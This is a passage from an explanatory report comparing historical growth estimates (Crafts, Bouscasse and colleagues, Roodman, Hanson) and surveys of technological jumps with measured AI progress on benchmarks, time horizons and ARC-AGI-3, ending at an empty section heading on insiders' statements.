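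The complaint about workshops is more serious for the estimates, because if the supposedly stagnant trades were making better or cheaper goods that nobody counted, the total itself is too low.

One check is to separate the growth that comes from using more capital and labour from the rest, which economists call total factor productivity growth. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2002) estimates that output grew by 1.7 percent a year from 1780 to 1831. Extra capital accounts for 0.6 percentage points of that and extra labour for 0.8, which leaves 0.3 for productivity. Charles Feinstein, using the older income figures, had estimated productivity growth at 1.3 percent a year for 1801–30.

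Pol Antràs and Hans-Joachim Voth tested the lower estimate without using output data. If an economy gets more from the same resources, the people who supply them can earn more relative to the price of what is produced. Antràs and Voth compared wages, rents and profits with prices, and got productivity growth of 0.1 percent a year for 1770–1801 and 0.5 percent for 1801–31. These figures are much closer to Crafts's estimates than to Feinstein's. They do not fully resolve Berg and Hudson's objection, because a price index that is not adjusted for better quality would understate productivity growth here too. But the unrecorded gains would have to be large to bring growth up to the older, higher estimates.

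### What steam added to growth

Productivity grew slowly despite the age's famous inventions, partly because very few people used the steam engine at first. Britain had about 35,000 horsepower of steam in 1800 and 160,000 in 1830, when steam had only just caught up with water power. Crafts (2003) estimates in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* that steam engines then made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power.

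Crafts estimates steam's contribution to economic growth by multiplying its share of national income by the growth rate of steam power. From 1760 to 1800, income from steam engines was about 0.1 percent of national income, and their total horsepower grew by 4.3 percent a year. Even if the number of workers had not increased, this would have added 0.001 × 4.3, or about 0.004 of a percentage point, to the yearly growth of output per worker. When he includes improvements in the engines themselves, the figure stays below 0.01 of a point until 1830, then rises to 0.24 in 1830–60, mostly because of railways.

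Nick von Tunzelmann had earlier calculated how much the country would have lost without Watt's engine, if its users had gone back to older engines and other sources of power. He put the loss at about 0.1 percent of national income in 1800. Watt had doubled the work an engine could do with a bushel of coal, but too few people used his engine for the saving to make much difference to national income.

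Both methods leave out whatever steam made possible in other trades. Von Tunzelmann looked for such effects in textiles, where he thought them most likely, and found that inventors had developed all the famous machines for other sources of power. Crafts thinks these wider effects were small before 1850 but may have been much larger afterwards, when better engines helped factories to grow and steamships cut the cost of trade. On his figures, steam's influence peaked in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, some eighty years or more after Watt, and including the wider effects would probably make it later still. By comparison, electricity took about forty years to give American productivity its main boost.

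Crafts still defends the idea of an Industrial Revolution despite these results. His 2002 paper adds up the contributions of cotton, wool, iron, canals, ships and railways to growth in output per worker, whether or not they used steam. Output per worker grew by 0.78 percent a year between 1780 and 1860, and these industries contributed 0.46 percentage points of that. The growth rate was slightly less than 0.5 percentage points higher than before 1780, so the modernised industries could account for nearly all of the increase. Crafts concludes that it remains "perfectly feasible" to credit technology with the acceleration that made the period a historical discontinuity, which in this report's terms is a bend. He also points out that such fast population growth would have reduced output per worker in earlier centuries.

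### When English growth began

Stephen Broadberry and colleagues looked for a change in the growth rate over a much longer period. In 2015 they published estimates of output per head from 1270 to 1870, built from separate figures for farming, industry and services. Output per head grew by about 0.2 percent a year in England between 1270 and 1700, and by 0.48 percent a year in Britain between 1700 and 1870. At those rates it rose by a factor of about 2.4 in the first 430 years and 2.3 in the next 170. Growth came in spells, the strongest around the Black Death and in the later seventeenth century, and output per head mostly held steady between them.

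Income per head can rise without any improvement in technique, though. After the plague of 1348 killed about a third of the English, the survivors had more land each and earned more. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, tried to remove this effect. They assumed that when land is fixed, each extra worker adds less than the one before, so wages fall as population rises. In their simplest model, the real wage W depends on productivity A and the number of workers L in this way:

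W = constant × A ÷ L^α

To find α, they compared wages and population in the 1340s and the 1360s. They skipped the 1350s because a 1351 law tried to hold wages at their pre-plague level. The comparison gave α = 0.7, which means a 10 percent fall in population raises wages by nearly 8 percent. Once they knew α, they could calculate productivity from wages and population. For example, if population doubles and wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 1.62.

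By the 1630s England had almost exactly the same wages and population as in 1300, so on this reasoning its productivity had not grown in more than three centuries. After that, wages and population began to rise together. Bouscasse and colleagues date the start of sustained growth to about 1600, but the date is uncertain, since their simplest model gives only a 73 percent chance that it began before 1680.

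They then made the model more realistic, first by allowing for growth in capital and then by letting land become less important after 1760, as coal replaced firewood and fodder for working animals. Each change lowered estimated productivity growth.

| Productivity growth (percent a decade) | From about 1600 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4 | 19 |
| Capital added | 3 | 16 |
| Capital added, and land allowed to matter less | 2 | 5 |

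All three versions are based on the same wages and population. The bend after 1810 looks enormous in the first two and modest in the third because much of it is counted in the third as an escape from dependence on land. Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that whether to call this an increase in productivity depends on how detailed a model one wants. A reader who sees only the headline figure of 5 percent could easily conclude that nothing dramatic happened in the nineteenth century.

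Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the change in land's importance to the steam engine, which is hard to reconcile with Crafts's very small estimates for steam before 1830. The most likely explanation for the discrepancy is that most of the coal burned in these decades went into hearths, furnaces and kilns, where it reduced the need for land without powering machines.

The exact growth rates are also less certain than the date. In a draft, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023) estimated that productivity grew 3 percent a decade from 1600 to 1760 and 6 percent a decade afterwards. In the later version, they get similar figures if they accept estimates that the English worked many more days a year in 1800 than in 1500. Broadberry finds slow growth from the thirteenth century, while they find none before 1600. Both findings can be roughly right, because Broadberry measures income per head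 and they measure productivity.

### Separate eras or a single curve

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) models estimated world output over the past two million years as hunting, farming and industrial eras, each with its own constant growth rate. Output grew a few hundredfold in each era, and each new era's growth was roughly a hundred times faster than the last. In a later article, Hanson estimated that output doubled about every 250,000 years in the hunting era, every 900 years in the farming era and every 15 years in the industrial era.

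A sum of this kind behaves like the economy with the small cotton sector, because each new era starts as a negligible part of the total. In Hanson's preferred formula, eras can also complement or replace each other. He thinks farming replaced hunting, while industry grew alongside farming, which made the Industrial Revolution the smoother of the two transitions. He also thinks the pattern "weakly suggests" that another era could arrive within a century, with output doubling in days. The evidence is weak because three eras provide only two transitions from which to predict a third.

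The economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that a single process had driven long-run growth. Anyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. If twice as many people have twice as many ideas, and each idea raises everyone's output, then technology improves twice as fast. For most of history people used extra food to raise more children, so better technology led to more people, who had more ideas. The population's percentage growth rate should therefore be proportional to its size.

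Growth of this sort is hyperbolic, meaning that the percentage rate itself rises as the total grows. The general equation, with output Y, a constant a and a strength of feedback b, is

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Dividing both sides by Y shows that the growth rate is aY^b. If b is zero, the rate is always a and growth is exponential. If b is more than zero, the rate rises with output. To solve the equation, move the terms in Y to one side and integrate from output Y₀ at time zero, which gives

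Y^(−b) = Y₀^(−b) − abt

The right-hand side shrinks steadily and reaches zero when t = 1/(abY₀^b), at which point Y is infinite. If Y₀ = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 1, then Y = 1/(1 − 0.01t). Output starts growing at 1 percent a year. It reaches 2 at year 50, 4 at year 75 and 8 at year 87.5, with each doubling taking half as long as the last, and becomes infinite at year 100. With exponential growth at 1 percent, output would double about every seventy years and never become infinite.

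In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve like this to two thousand years of population figures and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The world population's growth rate began to fall about a decade later. People had fewer children as they grew richer, so one step in Kremer's chain of causes no longer held.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, revived the idea and added chance to it. In his version, a plague or a lucky run of inventions pushes output off the curve, and growth continues from the new level. He estimates b at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC, which means each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the one before. Growth accelerates less sharply than with b = 1, but the curve still reaches infinity on a definite date.

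Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. In his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he notes that the infinities disappear once the model includes natural resources that people can use up, and that explosion can then lead to collapse. He infers that the world economy tends towards instability over the long term, rather than towards the steady growth that rich countries have known for the last century or so.

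Hanson sees the Industrial Revolution as the start of a new era, without which farming societies might have gone on doubling their output every nine hundred years. For Kremer and Roodman, nothing special need have happened around 1760. In their account, output follows a hyperbolic curve, which has no single turning point. Growth had been speeding up since prehistory, and around the eighteenth century it became fast enough to notice within a lifetime.

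### Guesswork about the ancient world

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, examined the evidence for the single curve and rejected its simplest form, in which the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. He doubted it mainly because the figures for the ancient world are largely guesses, and because the apparent fit depends heavily on the rapid growth of the last few centuries, which any theory of an industrial revolution would also predict.

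The first doubt applies to Hanson as well. He took most of his figures from the economist Brad De Long, who had joined modern estimates of output to much older estimates of population. Hanson's "output" for the early period is therefore mostly a count of people. Harley found the same fault in Deane and Cole, but here it affects a series covering a million years. The count itself is not known, and published estimates of the world's population in 5000 BC range from about 5 million to 20 million. If there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC, the lower figure implies growth of 0.0045 percent a year and the higher one 0.032 percent, seven times as much. Hanson's curve depends on how growth rates changed in prehistory, so it cannot be more reliable than these estimates.

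The better-documented centuries do not fit the simple version well either. In the figures Kremer used, world population more than tripled from 1000 BC to AD 1, growing by about 0.12 percent a year. With b = 1 it should have grown even faster after that, but growth slowed to about 0.04 percent a year over the next thousand years.

Roodman replied in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Garfinkel had tested the wrong thing. He thinks it matters little whether b is exactly 1, because any value above zero still gives accelerating growth and a date at which the curve becomes infinite. The mathematics is correct, and a model with random shocks can also accommodate a millennium of slow growth. But the larger the departures from its curve that a model allows, the less any one period can count as evidence against it. Roodman acknowledged in the same discussion that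 elaborate mathematics may not add much when the data are so poor.

Kremer had one argument that does not depend on the shape of the growth curve. Rising seas separated several populations at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the largest population should have had the most advanced technology by the time Europeans reached the others. The order was as he predicted: Eurasia and Africa first, then the Americas, Australia, Tasmania, and last Flinders Island, whose few inhabitants had died out. This is suggestive at most, because there are only five places and they differed in climate, crops and animals. But it supports the idea that larger populations innovate more, which could have been true even if growth came in bursts.

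In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who had relied on the accelerating curve in his writing about the future, called it a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the past data. That seems about right. Growth was faster among farmers than among hunters, and it is far faster now. We cannot determine from ancient data whether growth sped up in two large steps or accelerated continuously. The English evidence looks more like steps, with no detectable growth in productivity before 1600. But that evidence covers only England, and Kremer's figures imply growth of about 0.4 percent a decade in the later Middle Ages, which is too small for Bouscasse and colleagues to rule out even there.

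The choice between the two views affects what people expect next. If higher output once led to more inventors but no longer does, machines that could invent might restore that feedback loop, which is why people who forecast the effects of AI care about b.

### Dates and causes

A long series of figures can show that growth changed pace, and can sometimes rule out a proposed cause by showing that growth started before it. Many economists have traced English growth to the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which gave Parliament more control over the crown and made property more secure. But in the simplest model of Bouscasse and colleagues, productivity had already risen by 34 percent between 1600 and 1680. It grew by 4.2 percent a decade from 1640 to 1680 and by 4.5 percent a decade from then until 1810, with no sign of a sudden change after 1688. By this dating, Boyle's air-pump and the *Principia*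 also came too late to have started growth, though they may have helped sustain it.

Many changes happened at roughly the right time to explain the growth. Around 1600, more people were learning to read, printed books were cheap, overseas trade was growing, and Henry VIII's sale of monastic land had changed who owned the countryside. London's population rose from 55,000 in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. Growth figures alone cannot show which of these changes mattered.

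Historians disagree in the same way about the later acceleration. Mokyr credits Britain's unusually skilled craftsmen. Berg and Hudson, in *Slavery, Atlantic trade and skills*, reply that the timing and regional concentration of industry point to Britain's dominance in Atlantic trade, including the slave trade and the Caribbean plantations, as the major cause. Both explanations are compatible with growth of 1.4 percent a year, so to choose between them historians have to look at where the workshops were, what they made and who bought their goods.

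Totals also obscure changes in kind, because they measure different things in a common unit. Figures from Wrigley, which Bouscasse and colleagues reprint, show that energy use in England and Wales rose elevenfold, from 169 petajoules in 1700 to 1,835 in 1850. That total combines sources as different as horses and coal. Coal's share rose from half to 92 percent over the period, while energy from all other sources, including firewood, draught animals, wind, water and human muscle, grew by only 72 percent.

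## Measured performance of past technologies and of AI

The Cornish records of duty showed how quickly the steam engine improved, which figures for national output could not. Researchers have since collected similar series for ships, bridges, explosives and many other things, partly to find out how often a technology leaps ahead of its earlier trend. They can apply the same method to AI because developers and outside testers publish scores for almost every new model.

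### Counting a jump in years

To measure a jump, a researcher chooses a metric, fits a trend to the earlier figures, and calculates how many years the new figure is ahead of that trend. Suppose a metric has been rising by 10 units a year and has reached 500. Five years later the trend predicts 550, but a new device reaches 610. The extra 60 units would have taken six more years at the old pace, so this is a six-year jump.

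Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress lets people compare ships with explosives, but the result depends on the trend they assume. Suppose a metric rises from 100 to 200 in ten years and then reaches 800 a year later. The first two figures fit both a straight line and steady percentage growth, so they can't be used to tell which trend is right. If the trend is a straight line, the metric gains 10 units a year, so the last 600 units are sixty years of progress in one, a 59-year jump. If the trend is steady percentage growth, the metric doubles every ten years, so the rise from 200 to 800 is twenty years of progress in one, a 19-year jump.

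### A survey of 38 trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) applies this method to 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, wanted to know whether AI was likely to improve abruptly. It counted jumps of at least ten years, and called those of at least a hundred years large. Twenty trends had at least one jump, and fifteen had a large one.

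Many of these jumps are unconvincing because the earlier figures are so few or so erratic that almost any new point would miss the forecast. One of the researchers therefore judged which jumps clearly departed from an established trend. Only ten events produced large jumps that passed this test, in twelve of the 38 trends.

The atomic bomb is the clearest case of a sudden jump in performance. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT match the effect of one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives rose from roughly 0.5 to 2 on this scale, or two doublings. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, rated about 4,500, which is about eleven more doublings, or some 5,600 years of progress at the earlier pace. AI Impacts puts the jump at about 7,000 years. With linear growth instead of steady doubling, the same rough figures give about three million years. The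 exact number means little because it depends on the trend assumed, but no reasonable trend would have predicted the bomb.

Another of the ten events is the first telegraph cable under the Atlantic, laid in 1858. Until then a message had to go by ship, which took over a week. The survey measures the cable as a 2,085-year jump in the speed of sending a short message. However, Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the cable took sixteen hours to carry 98 words. At that rate, about six words an hour, a message of more than 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so there was no jump for long documents. The cable also failed after about a month, and the next working cable came eight years later.

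The survey cannot show how common jumps are, because the researchers went looking for them. They collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching for pictures of abrupt graphs (AI Impacts, 2019). Suppose 50 of every 1,000 trends contain a large, clear jump, and people suggest half of these but only one in twenty of the rest. They will suggest 25 trends with a jump and about 48 without, so about a third of the list will contain a jump, although the true rate is 5 percent. The survey's rate is 32 percent, which the researchers treat as an upper limit.

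*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a lower estimate from a different list. It reports big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and assumes that closer investigation would confirm a third of them, or 4 in 50. Large, clear jumps therefore seem uncommon, but not rare enough to rule out for a new technology. In the trends that AI Impacts studied, such jumps accounted for an average of 14 percent of all progress.

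### How a metric produces a jump

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, yet aeroplanes had not suddenly become faster. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if the aeroplane could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But an aeroplane could not set the Atlantic record until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Aeroplanes became faster every year while their range was still too short, so years of progress in speed appeared in the record all at once. Somebody who followed speed and range separately could have foreseen the jump. Grace thinks this was also true of the first intercontinental missiles, in 1957.

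A technology may also improve suddenly on one metric but not on another. Nuclear weapons were far more powerful for their weight than other explosives, but on the weak evidence available they were not clearly cheaper for the same explosive force. American deaths from syphilis were already falling before penicillin, and it produced no sudden further drop. The previous drug seems to have worked about as well for patients who could tolerate it. Penicillin's main advantage was that it was much less unpleasant, which the death rate does not measure.

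Single features of products, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, were the most erratic metrics in the survey, averaging 4.6 jumps per trend compared with 0.7 for everything else. A rich or determined builder can make something enormous whether or not anyone needs it. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel did so with the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the late 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and apparently never filled its holds.

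If ship sizes had been growing by a steady percentage, Brunel's *Great Eastern* was a jump of about 400 years. But Grace found that the size of British warships had followed something closer to a hyperbolic curve, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the jump was 11 or 13 years. Ships did not keep growing along the curve, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

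Jumps in progress often coincide with sharp changes in its rate. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. For decades researchers raised the record temperature for superconductivity by an average of 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 they found a ceramic that superconducted above 90 kelvin, or about −180 °C, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Of the 38 trends, 15 had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a warning that more fast progress may follow.

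A jump and a bend are easy to confuse, though, when the figures are sparse. AI Impacts reports that the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43 after the invention of printing, which is a bend. Buringh and van Zanden's totals show a jump instead. By their figures, output doubled about every 52 years from the fifteenth century to the eighteenth, but only every 92 years from the sixteenth to the eighteenth. Starting in the fifteenth century spreads the jump over three centuries and makes it look like faster growth, which may be why the two accounts differ.

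### Breaks within industries

Business historians have also used long data series to study what happens to firms after a technological break. In the best-known study, published in 1986, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson found that technology in the airline, cement and minicomputer industries improved mostly in small steps, with occasional breakthroughs in each.

Tushman and Anderson divided these breakthroughs by their effect on what firms already knew, according to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*. Competence-enhancing changes let existing firms use their skills and so tend to strengthen the leaders, while competence-destroying changes make those skills much less useful and give newcomers a chance. One invention can do both. The jet engine made much of what piston-engine builders knew obsolete, but airlines kept their routes,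 airports and passengers. Tushman and Anderson found no competence-destroying change in the airline industry, which limited how far they could test their idea there.

In a later study, Anderson and Tushman followed cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980, and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. A break started what they called an era of ferment, in which rival designs competed until one became the standard. Most of the technical progress in the three industries happened in these eras. The design that made the break never became the standard, and sales always peaked after the standard had emerged.

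The steam engine partly fits this pattern, since Watt's first engines account for only a quarter of its total improvement and later work in Cornwall accounts for half. Three industries are too few to establish a rule, but measuring only the jump in such an industry would miss most of the change that followed.

### Benchmarks in AI

AI has an unusual number of series of performance measurements because its funders asked for them. According to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), researchers before the late 1980s judged AI much as other scientists judge their fields, through peer review and argument about theories. The results disappointed the funding agencies, and the United States government then pushed the field towards benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems on which anyone can score a program.

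Benchmarks made progress easy to see and compare, but they mostly scored programs on how accurate their predictions were. Programs got no credit for being understandable or using little electricity. Koch and Peterson argue that this helped ever-larger neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numbers called parameters, to displace other approaches. A move from many competing approaches to a single one is a change in kind that a chart of accuracy does not show.

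The survey by AI Impacts included two AI trends and found no jump of ten years in either. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and the largest jump, in 2008, put them only four years ahead of the trend. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet won an annual contest for labelling photographs, a victory from which people often date the modern boom in AI. Its error rate was a few years ahead of the trend, but that trend rested on only two years of earlier contests, so it is a weak basis for judging what anyone should have expected.

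### Emergent abilities

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), at Google and elsewhere, claimed that some of these models' abilities appear suddenly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

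On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then did much better than chance. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. On a test of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and its developers suspected a fault in the design. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design.

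These curves plot scores against model size, not date. A company could train all the sizes in the same month, so a steep curve does not mean that AI improved suddenly. The points can also be far apart. Four models of the GPT-3 family were open to outside researchers in March 2023, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. Nobody could tell from those four whether an ability appeared gradually or abruptly between the two largest sizes.

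In a 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the suddenness came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.98, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.11 (0.8¹⁰) to 0.35 to 0.82. A modest improvement on each step therefore raises the score on the whole task more than sevenfold.

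They put this into a formula. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words and numbers. If the model has N parameters, they take its chance of getting one token right to be

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so p rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. The chance of getting L tokens right is then about p^L. If c is one billion and α is −0.5, models with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 billion parameters get a single token right 37, 73, 90 and 97 percent of the time. They get ten in a row right 0.005, 4, 37 and 73 percent of the time. On a chart, the second series looks like an ability that switches on somewhere after 10 billion parameters. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent of one another, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue, but its curves resemble the published ones.

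They then tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted the wrong digits in each answer, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the same answers showed steady improvement with model size. A model that gets a ten-token answer right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test of a hundred questions, so they also set more questions. They found that the small models had some ability to do the sums.

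Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 percent of these claims came from two all-or-nothing scoring methods. One required an answer to match the correct one exactly, and the other gave a mark only if the model rated the correct option above all the others. They then applied similarly strict scoring to networks that process images and produced "emergent" abilities where nobody had reported any.

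Wei and colleagues had foreseen part of this objection. They accepted that exact marking could hide gradual gains, but thought it an incomplete explanation because scores also rose suddenly on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and colleagues answered this reasonably well. On a question with two options, a model's mark goes from 0 to 1 when its confidence in the correct option rises from 49 to 51 percent. When they used a score that took account of confidence, the sudden rises in LaMDA's results disappeared. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists still did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

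The 2023 reply shows that the underlying skill can improve gradually, but users may still experience a jump. A bank balance with one wrong digit is of little use, and an aeroplane with a range of 1,500 miles could not cross a 1,600-mile ocean. In both cases, steady progress becomes valuable only after it passes a threshold. Researchers who measure the separate steps may be able to forecast when that will happen, which would make the jump less surprising, though users might still experience it.

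Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, report that finer scoring smooths some jumps in performance but not others. When researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, for example, some runs may acquire an ability while others do not. The average over many runs can then rise smoothly even though the ability is nearly all-or-nothing in each one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these jumps as contested.

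In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell think both sides are wrong to judge emergence by the shape of a performance curve. They use the word as it is used in the study of complex systems. A physicist can predict the behaviour of a gas from its temperature and pressure, without following each molecule. On this view, an ability is emergent if the network has organised itself so that a similarly simple description of its internal workings explains what it does. That would be a change in kind, whether or not the curve was steep. According to Berti and colleagues, researchers have begun to find such mechanisms for a handful of abilities, but have not tested most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues listed.

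### Epoch's index and the bend of 2024

A single benchmark measures progress poorly over a long period, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100 percent. Epoch AI, a research institute, therefore combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an undated analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before.

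OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and its o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024. *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, September 2026) reports a score of 167 for that model. The best score therefore rose by 16.5 points in the first 21 months and by about 25 in the next 21. Epoch AI's tables differ by a few tenths of a point between editions, which is too little to affect the comparison.

This is a bend in the trend, and growth has been steady since. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At 15 points a year, the best score should have reached about 166 by September 2026. Astra scored less than a point above that, which put it under three weeks ahead of the trend. Epoch AI later estimated growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year, using data to 1 September 2026. Against that slower trend, Astra was still only about seven weeks ahead.

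The main weakness of this evidence is that a point on the index, unlike a mile or a ton, is not a fixed amount of anything. If Epoch AI stretched the upper part of the scale, growth would seem to speed up, and if it compressed that part, the bend could disappear. The bend is therefore more convincing if it also appears in a measure with ordinary units.

### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model usually succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to these results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50 percent time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes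 a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. It grows a little less than fourfold in a year at the 196-day rate and seventeenfold at the 89-day rate. The 196-day figure includes the recent fast years, so growth before them must have been slower than that.

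This is also a bend, in roughly the same period as the one in Epoch's index, but its exact size is less certain. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR corrected an error and lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent reduction equals about a month of progress at the fastest rate. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter horizon, at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time.

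The figures up to early 2026 show no jump. GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes. Six months of growth would raise that to about 10 hours if the horizon doubled every four months, or nearly 15 hours if it doubled every 89 days. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives a figure within that range, about 12 hours, for the company's Claude Opus 4.6, released six months after GPT-5.

Nobody can say whether there has been a jump since then, because the test can't reliably measure the most capable models. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Models with horizons of 30 and 300 hours would both complete nearly all of the tasks, so the results could hardly distinguish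 them.

Small differences in reliability can also have a large effect on the time horizon. Suppose a task consists of equal steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets 98 percent of steps right has an even chance of completing about 34 steps in a row, because 0.98³⁴ is roughly 0.5. At 99 percent, it has an even chance of completing about 69. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon, even though accuracy on a single step rises by only one percentage point. Real tasks are less simple, since models can notice and correct mistakes, but the example shows why steady gains in accuracy can produce very fast growth in the time horizon.

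AI is also unlikely to show a jump by the historical survey's standards because it is already improving so quickly. If a model's horizon rose overnight from one working hour to 2,048 hours, about a working year, it would have doubled eleven times. At the slow rate of one doubling every 196 days, that would have taken about six years, so the rise would fall short of the survey's ten-year threshold for a jump. At the faster rate, it would have taken less than three years. Since enormous changes may not register as jumps when a trend is already steep, AI Impacts' finding of smooth progress in chess and image recognition is less reassuring than it seems.

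### ARC-AGI-3

The steepest recent rise was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It consists of small game-like environments in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The April 2026 revision of *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reports a score of 0.50 percent for the best AI model at the time of release. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent on 24 July (ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5*, July 2026), and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September.

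Whether Astra's score counts as a jump depends on the assumed trend, which can be fitted to only two earlier scores. From March to July the best score rose by about 7.4 points a month. At that rate, it would have reached about 40 percent in early September, so Astra was about three months ahead of a straight-line trend. But a score limited to between 0 and 100 percent seldom follows a straight line. It tends to rise slowly near both ends and quickly in the middle.

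One way to allow for this is to follow the odds of success instead. A score of 0.50 percent is odds of 1 to 199, and 30.16 percent is odds of about 0.43 to 1, so the odds had roughly tripled every month. At that rate, the score in early September would have been about 66 percent, slightly more than Astra achieved. By this measure there was no jump between July and September, though the series is too short to show whether the trend changed. The score rose by a very large amount in six months, but without scores for earlier models nobody can say how many years of previous progress that rise equals.

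The software that connects a model to the benchmark, called a harness, can affect the score as much as the model does. It passes each situation to the model, keeps track of what has happened and carries out the chosen moves. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the ARC Prize Foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for all companies' models. On the same day, it scored 99.9 percent with another of the foundation's harnesses, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task. The foundation reported both figures in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), and treats 62.7 percent as the one to compare with other models' scores.

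The 37-point difference between the two harnesses is larger than the 32.5-point difference between Opus 5 and Astra on the scores above. Anyone who compared Opus 5's 30 percent with Astra's 99.9 would credit the new model with a gain that came partly from the software around it. The Next Web made this objection in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (September 2026).

The higher figure still measures real performance, because people always use a model through some harness. When better care doubled the duty of the engine at Stray Park, the mine's owners saved as much coal as they would have with a better engine. But to measure how fast engines or models themselves are improving, a tester has to keep everything around them the same.

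## What participants and historians say about AI

In 2026 many of the people who build AI said publicly that their field was close to a break with its past. Shapin took similar statements from the seventeenth century as evidence of what people were attempting, whether or not they succeeded. His rule needs some care here, because AI researchers were mostly making predictions. Ricardo knew the economy of his time as well as anyone and was still wrong about its future. So far we have full testimony from only the first of Cohen's four kinds of witness, the people doing the work.

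### What insiders said in 2026

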